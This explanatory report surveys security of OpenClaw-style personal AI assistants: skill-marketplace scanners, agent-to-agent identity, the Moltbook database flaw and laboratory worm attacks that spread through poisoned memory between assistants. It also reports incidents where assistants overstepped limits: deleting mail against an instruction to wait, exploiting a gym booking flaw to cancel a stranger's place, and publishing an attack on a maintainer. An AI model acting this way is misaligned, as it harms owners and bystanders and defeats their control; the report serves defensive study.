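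The language-model scanner flagged 61.06% of the skills that the reviewers thought should be flagged, VirusTotal 25.11%, and the rule-based scanner 21.67%. The reviewers would have flagged 24.16% of the skills that no scanner flagged. The rule-based scanner raised the fewest false alarms, flagging fewer than 5% of the skills that the reviewers considered acceptable.

The reviewers flagged any skill with a definite concern that a person ought to examine, including risks to privacy or money. An antivirus service is not designed to find most of those, so these percentages do not measure how much malware gets through. The 276 skills also don't represent ClawHub as a whole, because their developers had not updated them since March and they exclude any malicious skill that ClawHub had removed before the June count.

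### Missed attacks and false alarms

*Demystifying Detectors*, which Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, comes closest to measuring how well scanners recognize malicious skills. They tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, some from real marketplaces and some that other researchers had written for testing. The table shows five of the scanners. If a scanner uses a language model, the table shows it with the model that gave it the best overall score.

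| Scanner | Marketplace that uses it | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | skillmd.com | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | ClawHub, skillmd.com | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| A.I.G (Tencent) | ClawHub | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| ClawHub's own rules | ClawHub | 92.6% | 0% |
| skill-vetter | None | 7.0% | 6.3% |

Of the scanners in use on a marketplace, skill-scanner did best on the researchers' overall measure. ClawHub's own rules flagged none of the benign skills and only 7.4% of the malicious ones. ClawHub combines several scanners with ClawScan's review, so none of these rows shows the error rate of its final verdict.

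The choice of model made a large difference. SkillSpector missed 5.8% of malicious skills with GPT-5.4 but 31.3% with Qwen3.6, a smaller model that raised far fewer false alarms. Verdicts also varied between identical runs. Yang and colleagues ran the scanners three times with Qwen3.6 on 129 skills from real marketplaces, and SkillSpector changed its verdict at least once on 57.4% of them and A.I.G on 64.3%. An attacker whose skill is rejected may therefore succeed by submitting it again, unless the marketplace bans the account first.

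In between 64% and 90% of their misses, the scanners that use a language model identified the malicious part of the skill but rated it too low or dismissed it. In 92 of its 177 misses, skill-vetter dismissed malicious instructions because the skill's own files contained no code to carry them out. ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites were instructions of this kind.

Such mistakes are partly fixable. The researchers rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address them. On one collection of 300 skills, with GPT-5.4, false alarms then fell from an average of 66 to 9, and misses fell from 11 to 6. But on a collection they had not used in their analysis, the improved version still missed 32 of 154 malicious skills with GPT-5.4, and 114 with Qwen3.6. A miss rate of 4.9% on one set of attacks is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate on attacks that look different.

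Marketplaces could also run each skill and watch what it does. In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) argue for both reading and running skills, because reading a skill cannot show which commands an assistant will run. They ran skills in a sandbox that recorded commands, file changes and network connections. They ran only skills that both their own language-model review and a marketplace scanner had flagged, so this step could confirm a warning but could not catch an attack that the earlier checks missed. They also used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model that may behave differently from the ones owners use now.

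### Why most warnings would be wrong

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the 65,175 listings Xiong and Zhang counted were malicious. If skill-scanner's error rates from the test held for the whole marketplace, the results would look like this.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 620 | 32 | 652 |
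| Benign | 11,485 | 53,038 | 64,523 |

The scanner would catch 620 of the 652 malicious skills but also flag about 11,500 benign ones, so only about 5% of its warnings would be correct. If 0.2% of listings were malicious, which is closer to what researchers could confirm in other large catalogues, about 1% of its warnings would be correct.

A skill that passed would still be much safer than one chosen at random. Under the 1% assumption, about one in 1,660 of the skills that passed would be malicious, compared with one in 100 before the scan. The scanner would be useful to an owner willing to avoid everything it flagged, including many harmless skills. But an owner who installs a few flagged skills without trouble will probably start to ignore the warnings.

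The real number of false alarms could be higher. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's reports on more than 84,000 ClawHub skills, and the reports recommended against installing 45.8% of them. Nobody has found evidence that anywhere near that many are malicious.

In an account of OpenClaw's security work, whose other figures run to the end of April 2026, its maintainers wrote that they had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a month. About 460 of these were appeals for a new scan from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious. The appeals don't give an error rate, because attackers don't report the malicious skills that a scanner misses, but they do show that false alarms took up much of the moderators' time. The figures are from before ClawHub added SkillSpector, which flags far more skills than VirusTotal did.

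A marketplace could reasonably block skills automatically only when the evidence is very strong, and use the more sensitive scanners to decide which skills people should examine. ClawHub's separate Review, Warn and Malicious labels allow for this. But at ten minutes each, the 12,100 warnings in the example would take about 2,000 hours to check, roughly a year's work for one person.

### Publishers and signatures

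A marketplace can also help users find out who made a skill. Xiong and Zhang found that 99.82% of ClawHub listings named an owner, but an account name does not prove who is behind it. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) described people claiming names that users would associate with someone else. For plugins, which are packages that extend OpenClaw itself, ClawHub requires the first part of the name to match the publisher's account, so only accounts with access to "@openclaw" can publish plugins under that name. A company whose name is already taken can ask ClawHub's staff to review the claim. ClawHub also stops skill authors from labeling their own work "verified", "official" or "trusted".

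Plugin publishers can link a package to a particular GitHub repository and publishing process, so they don't have to store a long-lived ClawHub password there that a thief could use to release a malicious update. This gives no protection if an attacker takes over the repository or the publisher is dishonest.

Verifying publishers helps most against impersonation. It also helps a marketplace remove everything from one source, which would have been useful when a single account uploaded 354 malicious skills. But the Roku skill came from a real maintainer and still had an undisclosed way to control it. Verification also doesn't stop an honest publisher from making mistakes or selling the account.

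Digital signatures address a different risk, that somebody changes a skill after its publisher or the marketplace has approved it. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code from the skill's files, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the files are unchanged. In June, Koc and colleagues described signing on ClawHub as "proposed, not yet implemented".

ClawHub introduced Skill Cards that month. OpenClaw says each card lists the skill's publisher, its origin, what it can do and what ClawScan found, and that ClawHub checks these details instead of copying the publisher's description. Owners can view the card on the website or with a command before installing the skill.

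Neither a card nor a signature would have stopped the Air Security skill, because the attack came from an outside page and the skill's own files never changed.

### Declared permissions

Declared permissions would help owners more if most skill authors listed them. Xiong and Zhang searched ClawHub for signs of twelve powerful capabilities, such as running commands or using credentials, and recorded 153,986 matches. Only 450 came from a formal declaration. The rest came from patterns in the text, some of which may only have mentioned a capability. They did not check how accurate their search was.

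Requiring declarations would therefore mean rejecting or changing a large part of the catalogue. Treating a missing declaration as a sign of malice would be worse, and it already causes some of the false alarms that Yang and colleagues found. A marketplace could instead refuse new releases that lack a complete declaration and give developers of older skills time to add one.

Even a complete list of what a skill needs doesn't restrict the skill unless the assistant enforces it. Android blocks an app from using the camera without permission, but a skill that declares only a Todoist key can still read other files if the assistant can. For now, declarations mainly let scanners and owners compare what a skill declares with what it contains.

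### Reviewers and reports

Human reviewers can judge a skill's purpose better than a pattern-matching program can, but few people leave any visible sign that they have examined a skill. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub listings had neither a star nor a comment. Only 1.72% had any comments, and a star may mean only that someone liked the idea.

Staff could concentrate on the most downloaded skills. The top 1% of listings, about 650 skills, accounted for 21% of all downloads in June, and the top 10% for 47%. Reviewing 650 skills by hand is feasible, though staff would have to review each new version too. Attackers could inflate download counts to make a skill look popular, but this would also bring it to reviewers' attention sooner.

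Human reviewers can also miss dangerous skills. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), based on 35,878 skills, reports that some attackers hide their instructions from the people who check them. Reviewers should use a scanner to help them examine the raw files, because the assistant may read text that a web page does not display.

ClawHub relies partly on users to report dangerous skills that get through. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says signed-in users can report malicious listings, undeclared credentials, suspicious installation steps and impersonation. Staff can hide a listing during an investigation, remove it or ban its publisher. ClawHub also checks daily for signs of abusive publishing and may automatically act against an account if the signs continue after a warning.

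ClawHub does not accept reports of security flaws in an honest author's code. It tells users to contact the author instead, and does not fix the skill. If the author no longer maintains the skill, a flaw that lets a stranger run a command by sending an email may stay in the catalogue even after someone has found it.

A marketplace can remove a malicious skill only after somebody notices it, and removal protects only people who have not yet installed it. Marketplaces could limit the harm to those who have by sending their assistants a command to disable the skill. This system would need protection, since anyone who took control of it could switch off useful skills on thousands of computers. Owners would still have to change any passwords the skill had already sent away.

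## What changes when assistants talk to other assistants?

Nobody can inspect another assistant's messages in advance, whereas a marketplace can inspect a skill before anyone installs it. How much this matters depends on who owns the other assistant. One owner may run several assistants on the same gateway, perhaps one for work and one for the household. Assistants that belong to different people may communicate directly, for example to schedule a dinner for their owners. Assistants also interact in public places such as large group chats and Moltbook, the social network for assistants, where an owner usually knows nothing about the other participants.

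### Several assistants with one owner

OpenClaw divides its assistants' work into sessions, each with its own conversation history. By default, an unsandboxed assistant can read and message every session on its gateway. Under an earlier default, described in a copy of the documentation from February 2026, an assistant could see only its current session and the sessions it had started.

The wider default lets one assistant pick up where another left off, but it can undo the precaution of limiting what each assistant can access. Suppose a shopkeeper runs one assistant that answers customers on Telegram and another that handles her email. The Telegram assistant has no access to her mailbox, but a customer could still trick it into searching the email assistant's conversations and replying with what it finds.

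OpenClaw hides some of this material. It removes text that looks like a password or key, and it leaves out the results of tool calls unless the assistant asks for them. A summary of a letter from the shopkeeper's doctor would get through, because it doesn't look like a password.

Putting the Telegram assistant in a sandbox would help more, since a sandboxed session can by default see only the sessions it started. But according to OpenClaw, assistants outside the sandbox can still read the sandboxed session's history. If the email assistant looks through the Telegram conversations, it will also read any instructions a customer has hidden there.

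When one session sends a message to another, the gateway marks it as coming from a session, not the user. The receiving model still has to take that mark into account, but the experiments on role confusion suggest that models often judge who sent a message by how it sounds instead.

The owner can restrict each assistant to its own sessions, list the pairs that may communicate, or switch off communication between assistants. OpenClaw doesn't count the default as a vulnerability under its trust model. That model works better for people than for assistants, because the shopkeeper trusts herself but separated her assistants since strangers can influence one of them.

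Claude Code sessions can also message each other by default. Anthropic says that a message contains only the text one Claude writes to another, never the sender's conversation history or files. A tricked session could still request private information from another, but it would have to get the other model to write that information in a message.

### Who sent the message?

Assistants with different owners have no shared gateway to verify their identities. Suppose Maya asks her assistant to arrange dinner with Tom, and Tom's assistant receives a message asking when he is free. The software around Tom's assistant must first verify that the message came from Maya's assistant. A display name is not enough, as Shapira and colleagues found when a researcher posed as an owner.

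The best-known standard for such exchanges is Agent2Agent, or A2A, which Google introduced in April 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. Under A2A, an assistant can have an Agent Card, a public file that lists what it can do and how others should log in. Its publisher can sign the card. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the signing software first puts the card into a standard form so that differences in spacing don't matter. The recipient then checks the signature with the publisher's public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the card.

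A signed card shows who published it, but anyone can copy a public file, so the assistant must also prove its identity when it makes a request. A2A's May 2025 specification required the receiving server to authenticate every request but left the two sides to arrange the passwords or keys themselves. Two companies with a contract can manage this, but it becomes a lot of work when every assistant must register separately with every partner.

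*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents, describes a draft proposal that would let an assistant identify itself to another party's login server without being registered there first. With a Client ID Metadata Document, the assistant's identifier is a web address, and the server reads the assistant's public keys from that address.

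AGNTCY also has its own credential, the Agent Badge, which contains the assistant's card. Strangers can verify the badge, but AGNTCY acknowledges that a valid one establishes only where the identity came from, and that the recipient still has to decide whether to trust the issuer. Tom's software could use a badge to check that it was dealing with Maya's assistant, but not to check whether an email had fooled that assistant an hour earlier.

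### What did the owner allow?

Maya asked her assistant to find a date for dinner with Tom. Knowing that a request came from her assistant doesn't show whether she also wanted it to ask for Tom's home address. Tom may be happy to share his free evenings but not the names of his medical appointments.

A2A 1.0 gives assistants a standard way to ask for permission. An assistant that lacks the authority for a step can pause the task and request that authority. If another assistant gave it the task, that assistant can also pause and pass the request on, until it reaches a person.

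AGNTCY explains that A2A leaves open what a person's approval covers, how long it lasts and how anyone can revoke it. By default, an assistant must not assume that an approval covers later messages in the same task. A request also has no field that names the action. The receiving assistant works out what the sender wants from ordinary text, so a conventional permission check has nothing definite to compare with a list of allowed actions.

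The problem grows when an assistant passes on part of a job. Suppose Tom's assistant asks a restaurant's assistant for a table. Tom's assistant should pass on permission to make one booking with a small deposit, not free use of Tom's card. If the restaurant's assistant then asks a payment company's assistant to take the deposit, it should pass on permission only for that. Without such limits, each assistant in the chain could be tricked into misusing its authority, which is the confused deputy problem Hardy described.

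AGNTCY sketches a digital permit that could carry these limits. It would name the person, the assistants acting for that person, the task, the allowed action and an expiry time. Each assistant in the chain could narrow what the permit allows but not expand it. A cryptographic key would keep a thief from using a copied permit. AGNTCY does not issue such permits yet.

Some agent software can already enforce standing permissions. An administrator lists the tools that an agent may use, such as one for searching Gmail, and decides which calls need a person's approval. The software checks the list at every call, so changes to it can take effect immediately. These checks would stop an assistant from using a forbidden tool, but not from using a permitted one for the wrong purpose.

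The proposed permit would solve only part of that problem. It could specify "book" and "this restaurant", but AGNTCY points out that the owner's larger objective is free-form prose, which no server can check a request against. A person who sees both the objective and the requested action can judge whether the action fits the objective.

### A trusted friend's message is still untrusted text

Checking a sender's identity and authority can keep out unauthorized messages, but a model may still treat an accepted message as an instruction. OpenClaw's experimental channel for assistants with different owners tries to prevent this. The channel's website, OpenClaw's *Reef*, summarizes the problem as "Trust does not transfer". Maya's assistant may be genuine and still pass on something harmful that it read elsewhere.

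Reef normally connects two assistants through a short-lived code. The owners also compare fingerprints, which are short strings derived from their assistants' encryption keys, through a separate channel such as a phone call. Each assistant's gateway then stores the other's key, so an impostor with a different key can't take the other assistant's place. The server that relays the messages can't read them.

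According to OpenClaw's *Reef* documentation, the sender's side checks a message for private information before encrypting it, and the recipient's side checks it for prompt injection after decrypting it. Fixed rules run first and block recognizable secrets. A language model then reviews the rest and can hold a doubtful message for the owner. If the screening fails, the message doesn't go through.

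An incoming message cannot trigger gateway commands or make the gateway open a link. By default, the assistant may send a friend at most three automatic replies a day, which also keeps two assistants from replying to each other endlessly.

OpenClaw treats the screening model as an extra layer and relies mainly on the keys, fixed checks and reply limits. This is sensible because the screening model also reads the attacker's text, and OpenClaw gives no error rates for it. By default, the screening model deliberately lets through project names, code and internal computer names as not sensitive, so an owner who wants to keep them private has to write a rule.

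Reef Protocol, a third-party ClawHub skill with a confusingly similar name, puts other assistants' messages into the conversation and automatically sends back the replies. The security audit on its ClawHub page flagged it because its instructions neither clearly limited who could message the assistant nor clearly required the owner's approval before a reply.

### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook is a forum where assistants post, comment and vote while humans watch. It has no pairing between friends. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 and said that assistants returned about every 30 minutes. Meta bought it in March.

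Three days after the launch, researchers at the security company Wiz found that they could read and change the site's entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the code the site sent to every visitor's browser contained a database key. This kind of key is safe to publish if the database has rules limiting what each visitor can see and change, but Moltbook had none. Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all the site's code.

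Moltbook's database held login tokens for 1.5 million assistant accounts, and anyone who copied a token could post and send messages as that account. It also held 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between assistants, some of which contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys. Wiz reported the flaw to Moltbook, and Jamieson O'Reilly had found it independently. Moltbook's first fix stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive tables. Wiz found that outsiders could still edit any post, and changed one to prove it. Moltbook fixed the last of these problems just under three hours after Wiz's first report.

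This was mostly an ordinary website flaw. The same mistake on a forum for humans would have leaked the same kinds of data. The stolen tokens controlled Moltbook accounts, not the assistants or their owners' computers. The OpenAI keys were more dangerous because they also worked outside Moltbook.

The ability to edit posts was more dangerous on Moltbook than it would have been on a human forum, because people usually ignore strange commands in popular posts, but an assistant may carry them out. An attacker could have put an instruction in the most widely read posts under well-known names. Wiz made only a harmless edit, so its report doesn't show how many assistants would have obeyed.

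Repairing the database made this attack harder, but an attacker could still open an account and post. Wiz found only 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million accounts, no limit on new registrations and no check that an author was an AI. Fortune (2026) quoted Gal Nagli of Wiz describing the network as "largely humans operating fleets of bots". Moltbook later added a puzzle to keep humans out, but a person can have an AI solve it, and even a puzzle that kept humans out would not stop hostile assistants.

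### Messages that spread themselves

A malicious forum post reaches only the assistants that read it. A worm, an attack that copies itself from one victim to the next, can reach many more. Among assistants it works like this:

1. An assistant reads a message from another assistant and accepts it as an instruction.
2. It saves the instruction in its persistent state, as in other memory poisoning.
3. It sends the instruction on to other assistants, and some of them do the same.

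None of these steps requires a flaw in the software, because the assistant uses tools that its owner gave it.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack on several copies of OpenClaw's 12 March version, which ran on one computer and communicated through a simulated chat channel. The researchers infected one assistant themselves and then let it approach the others. It could make three attempts on each target, each lasting up to eight conversation turns.

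The attack spread through a link to a web page, a recommended skill, or the text of a direct message. Its harmful action was to collect information about the computer, waste its resources, or fetch further orders from the attacker's server. The researchers ran 50 trials of each combination of route and harmful action on each of five models, 2,250 in total. They counted a trial as successful only if the target saved the instruction, carried out the harmful action after a restart, and passed the attack on in a later conversation. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

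| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66 | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73 | 89 | 71 | 78 |
| GLM-5 | 39 | 90 | 39 | 56 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42 | 87 | 39 | 56 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37 | 53 | 31 | 40 |
| Average | 51 | 82 | 55 | 63 |

Most direct-message attacks on GLM-5 failed, but nine in ten attacks through a skill succeeded. The skill figures may be too high, because the researchers say they scripted the pre-installed skill packages. Repeated attempts raised the success rate against Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, from 22% of trials on the first attempt to 40% within three attempts.

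Once the instruction was in the configuration file, it remained there after five restarts in all 90 trials in which the researchers checked. They also followed 90 chains of infection from one assistant to the next, each for at most five hops. The average chain was 4.8 hops long when the instruction spread through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Chains through direct messages were shortest because each model reworded the text and the instruction became vaguer as it spread, while the text of a shared web page or skill stays the same.

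In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) used language models to search for attack texts that would still work after an assistant summarized or paraphrased them. They tested the attack on three open-source assistant programs, which they did not name because the developers were still working on fixes. On each program, a single message led to a chain of three infected assistants. Another three-hop chain crossed from one program to another.

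After the first message, the attack spread without anyone having to do anything. The assistants reloaded the poisoned file and sent the attack on during their scheduled wake-ups, so shorter intervals between wake-ups made it spread faster. In one test, an assistant that could only handle files and messages passed the attack to one that could run commands, which then used its greater privileges to carry out the attacker's instructions.

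This evidence is weaker than the results for AgentWorm. Zha and Wang report that every attack worked with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both are small models from before 2026, and they don't give the number of trials. Their experiments still suggest that the attack depends more on a common design than on one program. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they adapted AgentWorm to Hermes, the assistant from Nous Research. The adapted version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, although Hermes's skill scanner had blocked the original every time.

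Both teams attacked only assistants they ran in closed test networks. Their results show that such a worm can work, but not whether one has spread among real owners' assistants. Zhang and colleagues expect a worm to spread more slowly outside the laboratory because real channels are full of other messages, people may notice a suspicious request, and some owners change the default settings.

### When an outbreak grows

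A worm tends to keep spreading while each infected assistant infects more than one other on average, and to die out when that average is below one. The average is *k* × *p*, where *k* is the number of clean assistants an infected one reaches before its owner repairs it, and *p* is the chance that each of them becomes infected.

Suppose each infected assistant reaches five others. If each of those has a 10% chance of being infected, an infected assistant infects 0.5 others on average, so 100 infections lead to about 50 more, then 25, and the outbreak fades. If the chance is 30%, the average is 1.5, and 100 infections lead to about 150 more, then 225. New infections then stop rising only when few clean assistants remain or owners start repairing infected ones faster.

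Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts per round and used the success rates they had measured to calculate that each infected assistant would infect 2.0 others per round with Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 with MiniMax-M2.5. In their simulation of 40,000 assistants, the share infected at any one time settled at 95 to 97% if owners repaired 5% of infections per round, and at 37 to 58% if they repaired half.

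The simulation assumes five contacts per round and lets all 40,000 assistants mix evenly. Many personal assistants talk only to their owner, so their *k* is zero. With one contact per round and owners repairing half of the infections, the simulated outbreak died out. The projection is therefore a warning about densely connected assistants, but it offers little evidence about today's owners because the study did not count their assistants' contacts.

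The projection may be too low in one respect. It uses the rate at which all parts of the attack succeeded, but an assistant can spread a worm without carrying out its harmful action. Kimi-K2.5 carried out the action in 48% of trials and passed the attack on in 55%, but it did both and also saved the instruction in only 40%. With five contacts, using the 55% rate would give about 2.8 new infections per round instead of 2.0.

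### Breaking the cycle

Zhang and colleagues restricted the shell to a few harmless commands or switched it off, which stopped all the harmful actions they tested. The assistants still saved the malicious instruction in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, because OpenClaw writes files and sends messages with tools other than the shell. An owner who saw no strange commands might therefore think an assistant was clean while it was still spreading the instruction.

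Written warnings reduced the attack's overall success rate on four models from 65% to 37% at best. The strongest warning told the assistant never to change its own files because of a message, web page or skill. But after an infection, the warning and the attacker's instruction were in the same trusted file, and the model often followed the more specific one.

OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the attack in every trial. The assistant could write only to a temporary copy of its files, which disappeared at the end of the session, so the instruction never became permanent. But none of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on. Most were templates or backups, so they are weak evidence of how running installations are configured.

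Zha and Wang propose a defence called RTW-A, which tracks untrusted text as it moves through the system. It locks the assistant's identity and configuration files, and allows only entries in a fixed format into long-term memory. If untrusted text may have entered any other file, the software does not load that file into a model that can take high-risk actions. When an assistant has to read something from outside, such as an email, it cannot take high-risk actions until a separate component clears it.

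Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete its cycle under these rules if the software catches every relevant read and correctly labels everything derived from untrusted text. The proof is almost immediate, because the rules forbid the steps that a worm needs. The hard part is building software that meets the proof's assumptions. They tried RTW-A on one of their three programs and report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated, but they give no figures for errors or delays.

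They also report that the assistant's ordinary work continued. But their list of high-risk actions includes sending email and messaging other systems, and many ordinary jobs require the assistant to do one of these after reading something from outside. Like the strict privilege rule David C favours, RTW-A applied literally would block the message to the brother in the iPad request, at least until something other than the model had cleared the receipt.

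## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

An assistant can do damage even when nobody means any harm. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls it "harmful misoperation" when an assistant turns a vague or incomplete request into irreversible actions its owner did not intend.

### A lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked her OpenClaw assistant to go through her main inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to TechBriefly (2026), she added "don't action until I tell you to". The assistant had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but on her main inbox it started deleting emails without waiting for her approval. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

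Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, and LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports hundreds deleted and archived. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only that the assistant reportedly "tried to delete" them. All three rely on what Yue posted.

LatestLY attributes the failure to compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation nears that limit, the software replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary kept the task but left out the instruction to wait, the assistant no longer had that instruction. This would explain why the trouble began with the larger inbox.

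Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with the model gpt-oss-120b. They told an assistant to suggest email deletions and wait for approval. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it, then told the assistant to continue but approved no deletions. In 100 sessions, the assistant never deleted an email before compaction. It deleted emails after compaction in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13.

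*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how models behaved with and without explicit limits on their authority. Across ten kinds of business and technical work, five models overstepped their authority in 62% of runs without the limits and in none with them. But in another part of the study, which included mailbox and calendar tasks, the models overstepped in 9% of runs even though they could see the limits.

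Evidence from real coding sessions is weaker. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that agents broke 29% of the rules that a summary had dropped (7 of 24) and 19% of those it had kept (26 of 137), a difference that could easily be chance. Compaction is a plausible explanation for what happened to Yue, but nobody has published the logs that would confirm it.

### A vague request

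Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student and startup founder in California, wanted to see what OpenClaw could do. According to an AFP report in the Taipei Times (2026), he told his assistant to join Moltbook "and other platforms". It created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a site where assistants look for romantic partners for their owners, and began screening potential dates. Luo told AFP he was looking for love, but said the profile did not show who he really was (The Star, *Hot bots*, 2026).

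To create the dating profile, the assistant only needed to be able to open an account on a website and describe its owner there. An owner can ask for such a profile to be taken down, but cannot undo the disclosure to people who have already read it. Whether the assistant exceeded its instructions is debatable. Read literally, the request covered MoltMatch because it was another platform for assistants, but few people would expect such a request to produce a dating profile.

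*A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested vague requests. In one case, a user in a hurry asked the assistant to delete the large files that were slowing things down and apply a "new default configuration" that the user never specified. The large files could have included the only backups. In every test of this kind, the assistant guessed what the user meant and took drastic actions, such as broad deletions, without asking. The audit had only 34 cases across six kinds of risk and used one model, MiniMax M2.1, which is now old, so the 0% pass rate on these tests is weak evidence about current assistants.

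Clearer requests do help. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave programming assistants harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement and changed nothing else. Owners rarely write such statements for everyday chores, and to do so they would have to foresee what might go wrong.

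### A way around an obstacle

Andrew Bird, head of AI at the Australian company Affinda, asked his OpenClaw assistant to book him into a popular morning class at his gym. The assistant, which used Claude, found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes weeks beyond the normal limit, according to a Men's Fitness report that drew on an investigation by ABC News in Australia.

Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the assistant could move him up. The gym's booking software checked whether users had permission to make a reservation, but apparently not whether they had permission to cancel one. The assistant tested this by cancelling the first person's place on the waiting list. It told Bird, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already", according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

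Bird told the assistant to undo the cancellation, but it could not. The other customer would have had to rejoin at the back of the queue. Bird then had the assistant draft an email telling the software company about the flaw, and he approved it before it was sent.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government agency responsible for cyber security, described the behavior as "specification gaming", or achieving a goal through a loophole that conflicts with what the user wanted. But ASD (2026) based its statement on the ABC's report, and the story comes largely from Bird. The software company would not discuss security matters, and Anthropic did not respond to the ABC. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, treated the episode as a warning about software flaws, but some of his readers doubted the story because Bird works in AI. One noticed that the ABC had written both "weeks"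 and "months" for how far ahead the assistant could book.

If the account is accurate, the assistant treated a question about what was possible as permission to try it on a real person.

### A job with almost no supervision

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement, and he rejected it. The project requires a person to be involved in new code and had set this task aside for beginners. As Willison describes, the account replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

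The account belonged to an OpenClaw assistant named MJ Rathbun, whose owner later came forward anonymously. In a statement that appears in Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the owner says the assistant's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. It ran in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, and could post on GitHub and publish to its website without review. When it reported a comment on its code, the owner usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". Its personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down".

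The owner denies ordering the article or reading it before publication. After the criticism began, the owner told the assistant to "act more professional". The assistant published an apology but left the article up. The owner kept the assistant running for six days after the article appeared. Shambaugh asked for the assistant to be shut down, and the account then stopped posting on GitHub.

It is unclear who decided to attack Shambaugh. He puts the odds at 75% that the assistant acted on its own, 20% that the owner directed or approved the article, and 5% that a person was posing as an AI. The assistant had been active for 59 hours without a break and wrote long posts faster than a person could have researched them, but no outsider has seen the owner's messages to it. Shambaugh rightly argues that the answer changes little for the victims, but if the owner ordered the article, this was deliberate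 harassment with a new tool and should not count as an accident.

### What could have prevented the harm

None of these cases shows any sign of prompt injection, so a filter against it would not have helped, though other limits could have. The assistants were acting on their owners' requests and, in Shambaugh's case, on a rejection made in good faith.

| Case | Narrower access | Reversible action | Confirmation |
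|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Let the assistant read and label mail, but not delete it | Move mail to a folder from which she can restore it | Ask before deleting anything |
| Luo's profile | Block it from opening new accounts | Save the profile as a private draft | Ask before publishing it |
| Bird's gym class | Allow only bookings in Bird's name | Depends on the gym's software | Ask before changing a booking |
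| Shambaugh's article | Allow code contributions, but not public posts | Save the article as a private draft | Ask before publishing it |

Yue had already told the model to ask for confirmation, but it could lose or ignore that instruction. The software has to block the action until she approves it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a small model to copy the user's rules into a separate list, which the software added to each summary. This preserved more than 90% of the rules but didn't guarantee that the main model would obey them.

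The largest test of these ideas is *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, by Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026). They used AI agents to rebuild 96 reported incidents offline, each with a matching version that lacked only the suspected cause. In one incident, a programming agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database. The rebuilt version had a test program that erased the live data when the agent ran it, while the matching version used a temporary database. Across the 96 incidents, agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the cause present, and in at most 1% without it.

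All five models caused more harm in the incidents without an attacker than in those with prompt injection. When the software required the user's confirmation or tracked where data came from and where it went, the models caused no harm. This is good evidence that such controls can work, but the confirmations were simulated, so the test did not measure how often a busy owner would click "yes".

The software around the model also made a large difference in the tests by Qu and colleagues. Three programming assistants with permissive settings overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model and program, while one that stops to ask did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the program.

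### People who never agreed to the risk

Yue chose to connect her inbox and stood to gain if the assistant tidied it, but the person at the front of Bird's queue had made no such choice and had nothing to gain. That person also could not see what the assistant was doing or switch it off.

Protecting the owner does not necessarily protect anyone else. MJ Rathbun's owner had followed common security advice by using a separate machine and accounts, which kept the owner's personal data out of the assistant's reach. But the assistant could still publish an attack on Shambaugh, a stranger, who had nobody to hold responsible because the owner was anonymous.

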